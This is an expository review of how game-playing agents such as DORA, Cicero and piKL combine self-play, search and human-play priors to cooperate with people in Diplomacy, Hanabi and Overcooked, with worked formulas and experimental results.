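# Combining language-model priors with search and self-play for human-compatible strategic play

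## How game-playing agents learn, plan and meet human partners

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. Researchers have built agents that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, largely by having the agents play against themselves. Games in which people depend on one another's help are harder because the agent has to work with human partners who have their own habits and expectations. One approach combines a model of how people play or talk, a planner that looks ahead, and learning from games against copies of the agent. The best-known agent of this kind is Meta's Cicero, which negotiates in English in the board game Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built it. More recent designs use large language models to propose moves, or to write a game's rules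 or a strategy as code.

### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War, which are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre, and a power may keep one army or fleet for every centre it controls. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve unowned, and the first player to control 18 wins. The only element of chance is the draw that assigns countries to players.

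Each turn begins with negotiation, when players may talk privately and make any non-binding promises they like. They then secretly write one order for each of their units and reveal all the orders at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a unit needs support to attack against resistance.

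Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) give this example from Diplomacy in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy. If Germany sends its army in Munich there too, the two armies bounce and neither enters. France can overcome this by ordering its unit in Marseilles to support the move, which makes it two against one. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the attack cuts the support and the armies bounce, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out. Players may also support each other's units directly, and much of the bargaining in the game concerns such support.

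Players can negotiate freely in full-press Diplomacy but cannot send messages in no-press Diplomacy, where they still find ways to communicate. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *No Press Diplomacy* that an order to support a neighbour's unit can serve as an offer of alliance.

Paquette and colleagues put the average number of possible orders in Diplomacy at 26 per unit. Any order for one unit can be combined with any order for the next, so a power with three units has about 17,600 combinations, and one with ten units has about 140 trillion. For all seven powers together, Anthony and colleagues estimated between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations per turn, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. No program can examine every option in Diplomacy, so any agent that plans ahead needs a way to narrow them to a short list first.

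Games often end in a draw, because players tend to band together against a leader. Researchers then usually apply sum-of-squares scoring. If player *i* controls $C_i$ supply centres, that player's score is

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Suppose four powers survive with 14, 10, 6 and 4 centres. The squares are 196, 100, 36 and 16, which add up to 348, so the scores are 56%, 29%, 10% and 5%. If the second power takes one centre from the first, its score rises to 35% and the leader's falls to 49%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so an average player gets one seventh, or about 14%. Any two players can still both gain if a third loses, which is why alliances are useful.

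### Policies, value functions and search

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy for France might send the army in Paris to Burgundy 60% of the time, send it to Picardy 25%, and hold it in Paris otherwise. When players move simultaneously, some randomness is usually necessary, since opponents who could predict France's orders would exploit them.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate people by predicting the moves they made in recorded games. Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet this way on more than 150,000 human games of Diplomacy. Given the player's earlier orders for the same turn, DipNet predicted the next unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% for an untrained network restricted to legal orders. It predicted a power's whole set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time.

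A value function is a learned estimate of the score a player can expect from a position. It might return 0.18, meaning an expected score of 18%, for a board on which France has just entered Burgundy. The estimate always depends on how the players are assumed to continue, so the same board is worth less to France if its neighbours are about to attack it together.

Search, or planning, means computing a move at play time by comparing the predicted results of several options. The method of Anthony and colleagues looks one turn ahead. It draws a set of candidate actions for France from a policy, and draws *B* sets of orders for the other six powers from a policy as well. It then applies the rules of the game to each pairing and averages the value function over the boards that result:

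$$\hat{Q}(a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} V\big(T(s, a, b_k)\big)$$

Here *s* is the current position, *a* is a candidate action for France, $b_k$ is the *k*-th set of orders for the other powers, *T* is the position that follows under the rules, and *V* is the value function. The agent plays the candidate with the highest average value.

Suppose a planner is comparing two candidate moves, with values invented for this example. In both, the army in Paris moves to Burgundy. In the first, the army in Marseilles captures Spain, and the board is worth 0.22 if Germany stays out of Burgundy and 0.17 if Germany contests it. In the second, the army in Marseilles supports the move to Burgundy, and the board is worth 0.18 either way. If Germany contests Burgundy in two of ten sampled replies, the first candidate averages 0.21 and is the better choice. If Germany contests it in nine of ten, the first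 averages 0.175 and the second is better. Only the prediction of Germany's move has changed, so a planner that predicts other players poorly can choose the worse move even when its calculations are correct.

Self-play means training an agent on games against, or alongside, copies of itself. Anthony and colleagues' version trains in rounds. In each round, search finds better moves than the current policy would make, and copies of the agent play many games using those moves. The policy is then trained to predict the moves that search chose, and the value function to predict how the games ended. If supported moves into Burgundy keep leading to good results, the copy playing France makes them more often, and the copy playing Germany adapts.

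### Why self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games

An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with a fugitive who must cross one of three equally safe bridges while a hunter waits at one of them. If each picks a bridge with equal probability, the fugitive escapes two times in three, and neither can do better by choosing differently.

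The fugitive's policy has a further property: it gives the same odds against any hunter at all, including one who is foolish or has never heard of equilibria. This holds more widely. A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value *v*, and that the first player has a policy $\pi^*$ with

$$u_1(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge v \quad \text{for every opposing policy } \sigma$$

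where $u_1$ is the first player's average payoff. A policy with this property is a minimax policy. In a balanced game, where neither side has an advantage, *v* is zero, so a player with a minimax policy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

Von Neumann's equilibria are also interchangeable. If one player takes a policy from one equilibrium and the opponent takes a policy from another, the pair is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) lists this among the reasons why equilibrium play is most compelling in these games. Two agents from different laboratories that each play an equilibrium policy therefore lose nothing by having trained separately.

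Self-play can find such a policy, given enough computing power and a suitable algorithm. An agent that always trains to beat its latest copy may cycle through the same strategies, such as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Fictitious play, a classical remedy, has each player respond to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies then converge to an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy guarantees only a minimum average score. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability only breaks even, on average, against an opponent who always plays rock.

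### Two conventions, equally good

Outside these games, the guarantee disappears. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) states that with more than two players, or with payoffs that are not zero-sum, different equilibria may have different values, and following an equilibrium policy guarantees nothing about performance. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each swerves left or right. They score 1 each if both choose their own left or both their own right, and 0 if they crash.

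| | Person: left | Person: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent: right | 0 | 1 |

Both "left, left" and "right, right" are equilibria, and neither is better than the other. An agent in self-play starts with a chance preference for one side, say left. Its copy does best by going left too, which strengthens the preference, and soon both score 1 every time. On a road where people go right, the agent scores 0 every time, because the two equilibria are not interchangeable and a driver going left crashes into one going right. More self-play cannot help, because the agent already has a perfect score in every game it trains on. A handful of recorded human games would have been enough to show which side people use.

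The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of regularity a convention. It solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions and sustains itself once people follow it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) applies his term to what agents learn in cooperative self-play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, observed the effect in a game with ten levers, where two players scored only if they pulled the same one. Nine levers were worth 1 point and one was worth 0.9. Self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed entirely to coordinate with self-play agents from other training runs.

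Self-play agents develop odder conventions in richer games. In the cooperative cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), they learned to place an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. The signal did not work with unfamiliar partners, and the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Language is the extreme case of such a convention. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) remark in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent with a free channel for messages and no human data would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with infinite computing power. Diplomacy without messages has a milder form of the same problem. DORA, an agent that learned from self-play alone, was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly with others in the seven-player game. An agent is human-compatible if it scores well with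 human partners and opponents because it fits their conventions and expectations.

### Positions that play never reaches

Human game records can show an agent which conventions people follow, but they cover some situations poorly. A rare situation is a position, a rule or a partner's behaviour that seldom or never appeared in the data or the training games. Diplomacy has examples of all three. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, had 46,148 human games to learn from, but still expected many of the more than 13,000 possible orders to appear infrequently. An agent that knows only the standard map may have to play on one of the many variants. A partner may deliberately write an impossible order as a hint to a third player. What counts as rare also depends on the training, because an opening that people play every day may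 never occur among self-play agents.

More self-play might seem to be the cure, since copies of an agent can play as many games as the computers allow. Game theory gives a reason for doubt. A player's expected payoff is a sum over the possible endings of the game, each weighted by its probability:

$$u(\pi) = \sum_z P_\pi(z)\,u(z)$$

If the policies $\pi$ never lead to some position, every ending beyond it has probability zero and drops out of the sum. A player can then change what they would do there without changing their payoff. Since an equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by changing their own policy, it can include foolish behaviour at that position, as long as this doesn't give the other player a reason to go there.

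An equilibrium strategy can fail to exploit an opponent's mistake, as in this small zero-sum game adapted from *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017). The first player can stop, in which case both get 0, or blunder. After a blunder, the second player can take 5 points from the first or decline them, in which case both get 0. "Stop" together with "decline" is an equilibrium because the first player gains nothing by blundering, and the second gains nothing by planning to take the points when the chance never comes. If a careless human does blunder, the second player gives up 5 available points. This is poor play, although the minimax guarantee still holds because the second player loses nothing.

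The usual fix is to assume that each player makes every possible move with at least some small probability ε, as if their hand might tremble, so that play can reach every position. Taking the points is then worth 5ε more than declining them, and it remains the right choice as ε shrinks towards zero. Theorists have worked out many variants of this idea, and Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, lists nine that a computer can find in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. These results don't help much with a game like Diplomacy, because they cover only two-player zero-sum games and Anthony and colleagues estimate the size of Diplomacy's tree at 10^900.

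It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. Poker programs that approximate ordinary equilibria have beaten teams of professionals despite it. But convergence theorems for self-play typically assume that training visits every position repeatedly, as Bakhtin and colleagues note for the method behind DORA, and no training run on a large game comes near that. In positions it has hardly visited, an agent relies on its networks to extrapolate from more familiar ones, and it has no minimax guarantee where it needs a partner's help.

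### Five ways to build an agent

Researchers have drawn five different conclusions about design.

- Train by self-play without any human games, and change the training method so that the agent does not come to depend on arbitrary conventions.
- Learn an anchor policy from human games, and penalise the planner for straying from it. Cicero extends this approach to negotiation.
- Ask a language model for candidate moves, or for their probabilities, and let search choose among them.
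- Have a language model write the rules of the game, or a strategy for it, as program code that a planner can search over or an agent can run.
- Let the language model choose the moves itself, with no separate planner.

Game-playing agents differ in how well they work with people and how well they cope with rare situations, and a design can do well on one and badly on the other. Records of human play show which conventions people follow, but they contain few unusual positions. A program that correctly implements the rules covers every legal position, but it contains no information about what a human partner will do there.

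## The case for self-play without human data

An agent that learns from human games picks up the players' habits along with their skill. Search can improve on those habits, but in a game as large as Diplomacy it compares only a short list of moves. If that list comes from a policy trained on human games, it may leave out strong moves that people rarely play. Self-play without human data isn't limited to the moves people favor, and it trains the agent on positions that no person has ever reached. It also needs no game records, which matters for a new game or an unusual map that nobody has played.

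Results from 2025 and 2026 have strengthened this view. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a war game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. Ataraxos learned from scratch by self-play, and it guesses an opponent's hidden pieces with a network trained only on its own games. Training it cost a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, although he had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

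*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in an online game where two players expand their armies across a map they can only partly see. The agent trained without human games, and its only reward was for winning or losing. It beat an earlier agent that had begun by imitating expert players 22–1, came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two highest-rated people 189–67 and 32–18. This shows that an agent can reach that level without human data, but it doesn't isolate the value of such data, because the new agent also had a different network and a much faster simulator.

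Both are two-player zero-sum games, so neither tests whether self-play works when players need one another's help, as they do in Diplomacy.

### How DORA learns Diplomacy from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA for a two-player version of Diplomacy and then for the full game. DORA has a proposal network, which suggests sets of orders, and a value network, which estimates how good a position is. Both start with random weights. On each turn of a training game, DORA samples 250 sets of orders for each player from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely.

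With two players, 50 candidates each make 2,500 pairings. The value network scores the board that follows each one, which gives a one-turn game small enough to solve approximately. DORA does this by regret matching. The method plays the one-turn game against itself for 256 rounds and keeps a running total, called the regret, for every candidate *a*:

$$R^{t+1}(a) = R^t(a) + v(a, b^t) - \sum_{a'} \sigma^t(a')\,v(a', b^t)$$

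Here $b^t$ is the opponent's move in round *t*, *v* is the value of the resulting board, and $\sigma^t$ is the player's current policy. A candidate's regret grows when it would have done better than the policy did on average. In the next round, the player chooses each candidate with probability proportional to its regret and skips those whose regret is negative.

Suppose France has three candidate moves with regrets of 0.30, 0.10 and −0.20, so it plays the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. Austria's next move makes the three worth 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. France's policy averages 0.15, so the regrets become 0.25, 0.25 and −0.15, and France now divides its play equally between the first two. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the policies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't extend to seven players, though similar methods have worked well in practice.

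Self-play can miss moves that people see. An equilibrium among 50 candidate moves is of little use if the best move isn't one of them. In one two-player game, an earlier version of the agent, playing France, had an army in Tyrolia, beside Austria's supply centres. Austria had more than 4 million legal combinations of orders, and only two of them would dislodge the army and leave Piedmont as its only retreat. The agent overlooked both and sent another unit to Piedmont. Its human opponent played one of the two, and France had to disband the army because it had nowhere to retreat.

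To fix this, DORA adds a double-oracle step. After finding an equilibrium among the candidates, it searches a larger pool for the move that does best against that equilibrium. If the gain is big enough, it adds the move to the candidates and solves the one-turn game again. The pool holds 1,000 moves in training, which is too few for random sampling to find much. DORA instead builds the pool by taking a good set of orders, picking a place on the map, and changing the orders of the units next to it. Agents trained this way reached an Elo rating of 1023, compared with 956 for agents with a random pool and 927 for agents without the step. The final version of DORA finds Austria's move in the Tyrolia position from its proposal network alone.

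DORA then trains both networks on the equilibrium σ. The proposal network learns to predict it, so that strong new moves appear among the candidates next time. The value network learns from this update:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,V\big(T(s,a)\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, *a* is a set of orders for all the players, σ(*a*) is its probability in the equilibrium, and *T*(*s*, *a*) is the position that follows. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, *r* is any reward received, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose there is no reward or discounting, a position has an estimated value of 0.50, and the equilibrium leads to positions with an average estimated value of 0.60. A learning rate of 0.1 then raises the first estimate to 0.51. The value network can therefore learn before the game ends, from its own estimates of positions one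 turn later.

### DORA with two players and with seven

In the two-player version of Diplomacy, France fights Austria on the standard map. Five leading players, including the one ranked first on the site webDiplomacy, played as many practice games against DORA as they wanted, then 26 games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. It averaged 87% overall, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own randomised moves.

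This play was superhuman but far from a minimax policy. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent solely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of their games. When DORA applied the double-oracle step during play as well as in training, the agent still won 85.8%.

In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another, so evenly matched agents would average 14.3%. The opponents included DipNet, which imitates human players, and Gray and colleagues' SearchBot, which adds one-turn search to networks trained on human games.

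| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among six SearchBots, but a single SearchBot scored almost nothing among six DORAs, so weak play doesn't explain DORA's result. This is clearer when two runs of DORA, trained with the same method from different random starting points, play each other. Each run scored well below 14.3% among copies of the other, although a run that was simply stronger should have scored above 14.3%.

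Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the runs settling on different equilibria. Two powers may both gain by attacking a third, but they must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and a support order works only if it matches the attack exactly. Either arrangement is stable once everyone expects it. An agent that expects a different arrangement from the other six players, all copies of another agent, issues useless orders while they cooperate with each other.

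The evidence for this is strong but indirect, because nobody has verified that any of these groups of agents is at an equilibrium. A lone outsider also meets positions that were rare in its own training, which may explain some of its losses. Either way, more self-play doesn't bring an agent closer to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues also started the same kind of training from networks that had learned from human games, and kept the human policy as the source of candidate moves. This agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000.

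Having more than two players isn't enough to cause this problem. Self-play has produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows that agents trained by self-play perform well against new opponents in games that are close to a set of separate two-player zero-sum games. In a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, which is far from that structure, agents from 30 separate training runs learned incompatible conventions.

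### Other-play

Supporters of self-play without human data can accept all this and still reply that the fault lies in how the agents train. Other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. It starts from a list Φ of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave it unchanged. Ordinary self-play looks for the policies that score best together. Other-play looks for those that score best when a random relabelling φ has scrambled the partner's policy:

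$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

*J* is the expected score, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies. In the game with ten levers, the nine levers worth 1 point are interchangeable. An agent that always pulls the third of them matches a partner whose lever labels are scrambled only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The lever worth 0.9 has no equivalent, so relabelling never moves it and two agents that choose it always match. Other-play agents learn to pull it and succeed with partners from other training runs.

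In larger games, other-play shows each agent a differently relabelled copy of the game. In Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints, the labels are the card colours. A convention such as "a red hint means discard your first card" fails in training because the partner may see that hint as blue. Pairs of separately trained agents scored 15.3 points out of 25 with other-play, up from 2.5. In a small test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

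Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the symmetries it is given. One Hanabi agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colours are reshuffled. Someone also has to supply the symmetries, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard.

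A more basic difficulty is that people do use arbitrary labels. For the two drivers on a narrow road, left and right are symmetric, so every policy scores 0.5 under other-play's objective, which therefore doesn't favor the side that people use. Diplomacy, by contrast, seems to have no symmetries to shuffle, because its map is irregular and each power has its own starting position. Other-play would then be the same as ordinary self-play.

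### Fictitious co-play

Another way to stop an agent from depending on one partner's habits is to train it with many partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) do this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method they call fictitious co-play. They first train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents settle on different conventions. They save a copy of each agent at the start of training, at the point where it earned half its final score, and at the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

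Training with the less skilled copies greatly improved the results. Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. They paired the new agent with a human proxy, an agent trained to stand in for human players. The pair delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained without the less skilled copies.

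The method also worked with people. In a study with 114 participants, people delivered more soup with the fictitious co-play agent than with any rival agent, and they preferred it as a partner. One of the rivals had trained with a model of human play. The result contrasts with that of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which found that agents trained without human data did far worse with a human proxy than with themselves. However, the human model that rival trained with came from only half of 25 recorded games, so the study doesn't show how the method compares with an agent that has plenty of human data.

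Fictitious co-play can prepare an agent only for the kinds of partner in its pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice. Every self-play partner learns to make onion soup, so the final agent never trains with a partner that prefers tomato soup. When a human partner starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. Strouse and colleagues also warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large pool.

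### Changing the game as well as the partner

Agents trained by fictitious co-play in one kitchen also fail in kitchens they haven't seen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent trained only with itself, but in a vast number of generated layouts, so a habit tied to one counter would be useless in the next game. When paired with people, it outscored agents trained with a pool of partners.

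Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents with varied partners in varied environments. In a simple foraging game, agents trained with only varied environments still developed private conventions. With new partners in new settings, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. In an Overcooked study with 73 people, the combined method scored higher than five others, although it had never trained in either of the kitchens used and four of the others had.

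These are the best results that agents trained without human data have achieved with people, and they come from short games in which two cooks share every reward. In their 2022 paper on no-press Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues observed that other-play and fictitious co-play had not proved competitive with humans in large collaborative games, and the kitchen studies since then don't change that. Building a pool of partners for Diplomacy would also take a lot of computation, since DORA's two-player training alone used 192 graphics processors for about a week. Even a pool of 32 such partners might not include one that cooperates as people do.

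## The case for planning that stays close to human play

An agent can learn people's conventions for cooperating in Diplomacy from recorded games, instead of relying on a pool of simulated partners to include them. But agents trained only to imitate people, by behavioural cloning, are weak because they copy people's mistakes as well as their conventions and often miss moves that people find by thinking ahead. In chess, the strongest Maia network imitates players rated about 1900 but plays hundreds of rating points below them.

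Search makes an agent trained to imitate people stronger, but it can also make the agent play less like them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) proposes a compromise called piKL. The planner still looks for moves that score well, but it is penalized for straying from a fixed anchor policy learned from human games. It also assumes that the other players are penalized in the same way. This should make the agent's own moves easier for people to work with and its predictions of their moves more accurate.

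### The piKL formula

The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy π and an anchor policy τ, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and large if π often makes moves that τ rarely makes. Suppose people choose actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. A policy that always plays A has a divergence of 0.36 from the human policy, and one that always plays C has a divergence of 4.6.

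Each player in piKL chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from action *a*, and λ is the anchor strength, the weight on the penalty. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy has a simple form. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier μ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero:

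$$Q(a) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0$$

The terms λ and μ are the same for every action, so they only rescale the probabilities. Solving for π(*a*) gives

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The planner multiplies each action's probability under the human anchor policy by a factor that grows with the action's score, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. It can never choose an action that has zero probability under the anchor policy, however high the action's score.

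Suppose A, B and C have expected scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30. At λ = 0.1, the factors are $e^{1}$, $e^{1.2}$ and $e^{3}$, or about 2.7, 3.3 and 20. Multiplying them by the human probabilities gives 1.90, 0.96 and 0.20, and dividing each product by their sum gives the fourth row of this table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Human probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
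| piKL, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

At λ = 1 the planner plays almost exactly as people do, but at λ = 0.01 it nearly always plays C, which people choose 1% of the time. Whether a given λ is large depends on how the game is scored. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, and useful values of λ lie between about 0.0001 and 0.1. In Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25 points, Jacob and colleagues used values as high as 50.

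### When the other players adjust too

In Diplomacy, the value of France's orders depends on what Germany is likely to do, and the reverse. Jacob and colleagues deal with this by repeating the calculation for all the players together. Their algorithm, piKL-hedge, adds the penalty to hedge, a standard method that works much like the regret matching in DORA. In each round, every player samples an action from its current policy, and then works out what each of its own actions would have scored against the actions that the others sampled. The next policy is

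$$\pi^{t}(a) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right)$$

$Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average score of action *a* over the rounds so far. The temperature κ makes early policies more random and shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, the expression reduces to the formula for fixed opponents. The agent then plays according to the average of its policies over all the rounds.

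In two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to an equilibrium of the penalised game, where neither player can gain by changing policy once the penalty for leaving the anchor is included. This is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game, and the error shrinks in proportion to λ. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, an economic model of imperfect players who choose worse actions less often.

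With seven players the guarantees are weaker. Jacob and colleagues prove that the final policy's divergence from the anchor is at most about *D*/λ, where *D* is the largest possible score. This bound holds for any number of players, but it still lets the policy move far from the anchor. In Diplomacy *D* is 1, so at λ = 0.1 the limit is 10. A policy could stay within that limit while always playing a move that people choose once in 22,000 times. The case for piKL in Diplomacy therefore depends on experiments.

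A strong enough penalty can rule out the wrong convention, as in the example of the two drivers on a narrow road. Suppose 90% of recorded drivers go right, and both players use this as their anchor. At λ = 1 the penalised game has only one equilibrium, in which each player goes right about 96% of the time, so the planner follows the human convention more reliably than people do. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is too weak, and the game has one equilibrium in which both almost always go right and another in which both almost always go left.

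### Chess, Go and Hanabi

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues could use the standard planner, Monte Carlo tree search. It explores one line of play at a time, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that are likely under a given policy. Earlier mathematical work had shown that this approximately maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty for departing from that policy. Jacob and colleagues therefore supplied a policy learned from human games and varied the constant *c*, which sets the policy's influence and plays the role of λ.

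They measured how often each agent's most likely move was the one a person had made, and how often the agent with search beat the imitator it was built on. These are the results at *c* = 2, with 50 lines of play per move:

| | Moves predicted by imitation alone | Moves predicted with search | Games search won against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 88.0% |
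| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 87.6% |

Search made the agents much stronger and slightly more human-like. These two goals conflicted only when the pull of the human policy was weak. When Jacob and colleagues reduced *c* to 0.5, the agents won even more games, 94.4% in chess and 96.4% in Go, but predicted human moves less well than plain imitation. By comparison, versions of KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

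Search probably helps predict human play because people search too. For players rated about 1900, it improved accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by about 2 points in the slowest games, where players have more time to calculate. It also helped more with strong players than with weak ones.

In Hanabi, imitation predicted 63.6% of human moves, and search without a penalty predicted 25.3%. Penalised search with λ = 10 was at least as accurate as imitation, and two copies of it playing together averaged 15.2 points, compared with 8.8 for two imitators. Two people averaged 15.9 points in the recorded training games. The planner mostly kept the human signals and avoided blunders, especially those that would have lost the game outright. The agents' scores come from play with their own copies, so they don't show how the planner would do with people.

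### Diplomacy with a penalty

For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues combined piKL-hedge with one-turn search over up to 30 sets of orders per player. The candidate orders came from a policy trained to imitate people, which also served as the anchor, and the value function was also learned from human games. One agent played against six copies of the imitation policy, so a score of 14.3% would mean it was no stronger than that policy.

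| Agent | Score against six imitators |
|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| piKL, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored about 50% higher. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher than search with no penalty and predicted people better. The mild penalty improved play, probably because the planner also applies it when predicting what the other six players will do, and better predictions help it choose better orders.

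This advantage depends on the other players. In a mixed pool of eight agents, only some of them human-like, piKL with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9% and an otherwise similar agent without the penalty scored 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the penalty helped little in that pool.

### A population of player types

Players differ in how far they depart from the anchor, and the same person may play one turn from habit and calculate carefully on the next. A single λ can't represent this variation. In their 2022 paper on no-press Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the fixed value with a probability distribution and called the method DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"). In every round of the calculation, each player draws a random λ from the distribution and uses the piKL policy for that value.

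Each λ can describe a type of player. Suppose Germany faces the choice between A, B and C above, and is equally likely to be a habitual player (λ = 1) or a calculating one (λ = 0.01). The habitual type plays C about 1% of the time and the calculating type nearly always does, so France should expect C about half the time and A about a third. No single λ gives this forecast. The mixture also keeps some probability on poor but common moves, which a single small λ would practically exclude.

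The agent always plays with a low λ. The other players don't know its type, so they respond to the population as a whole, which the agent can exploit. In the example of the two drivers, the planner could assume that people have λ = 1, which makes going right the only equilibrium. An agent with λ = 0.1 would then go right almost every time. It can play for score without adopting the wrong convention because it predicted its partner's behaviour using a strong anchor.

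Several familiar designs are special cases of this method:

| λ assumed for others | The agent's own λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | Behavioural cloning |
| Very large | 0 | Best response to cloned players |
| 0 | 0 | Ordinary equilibrium search, as in DORA |
| A mixture | Low | DiL-piKL |

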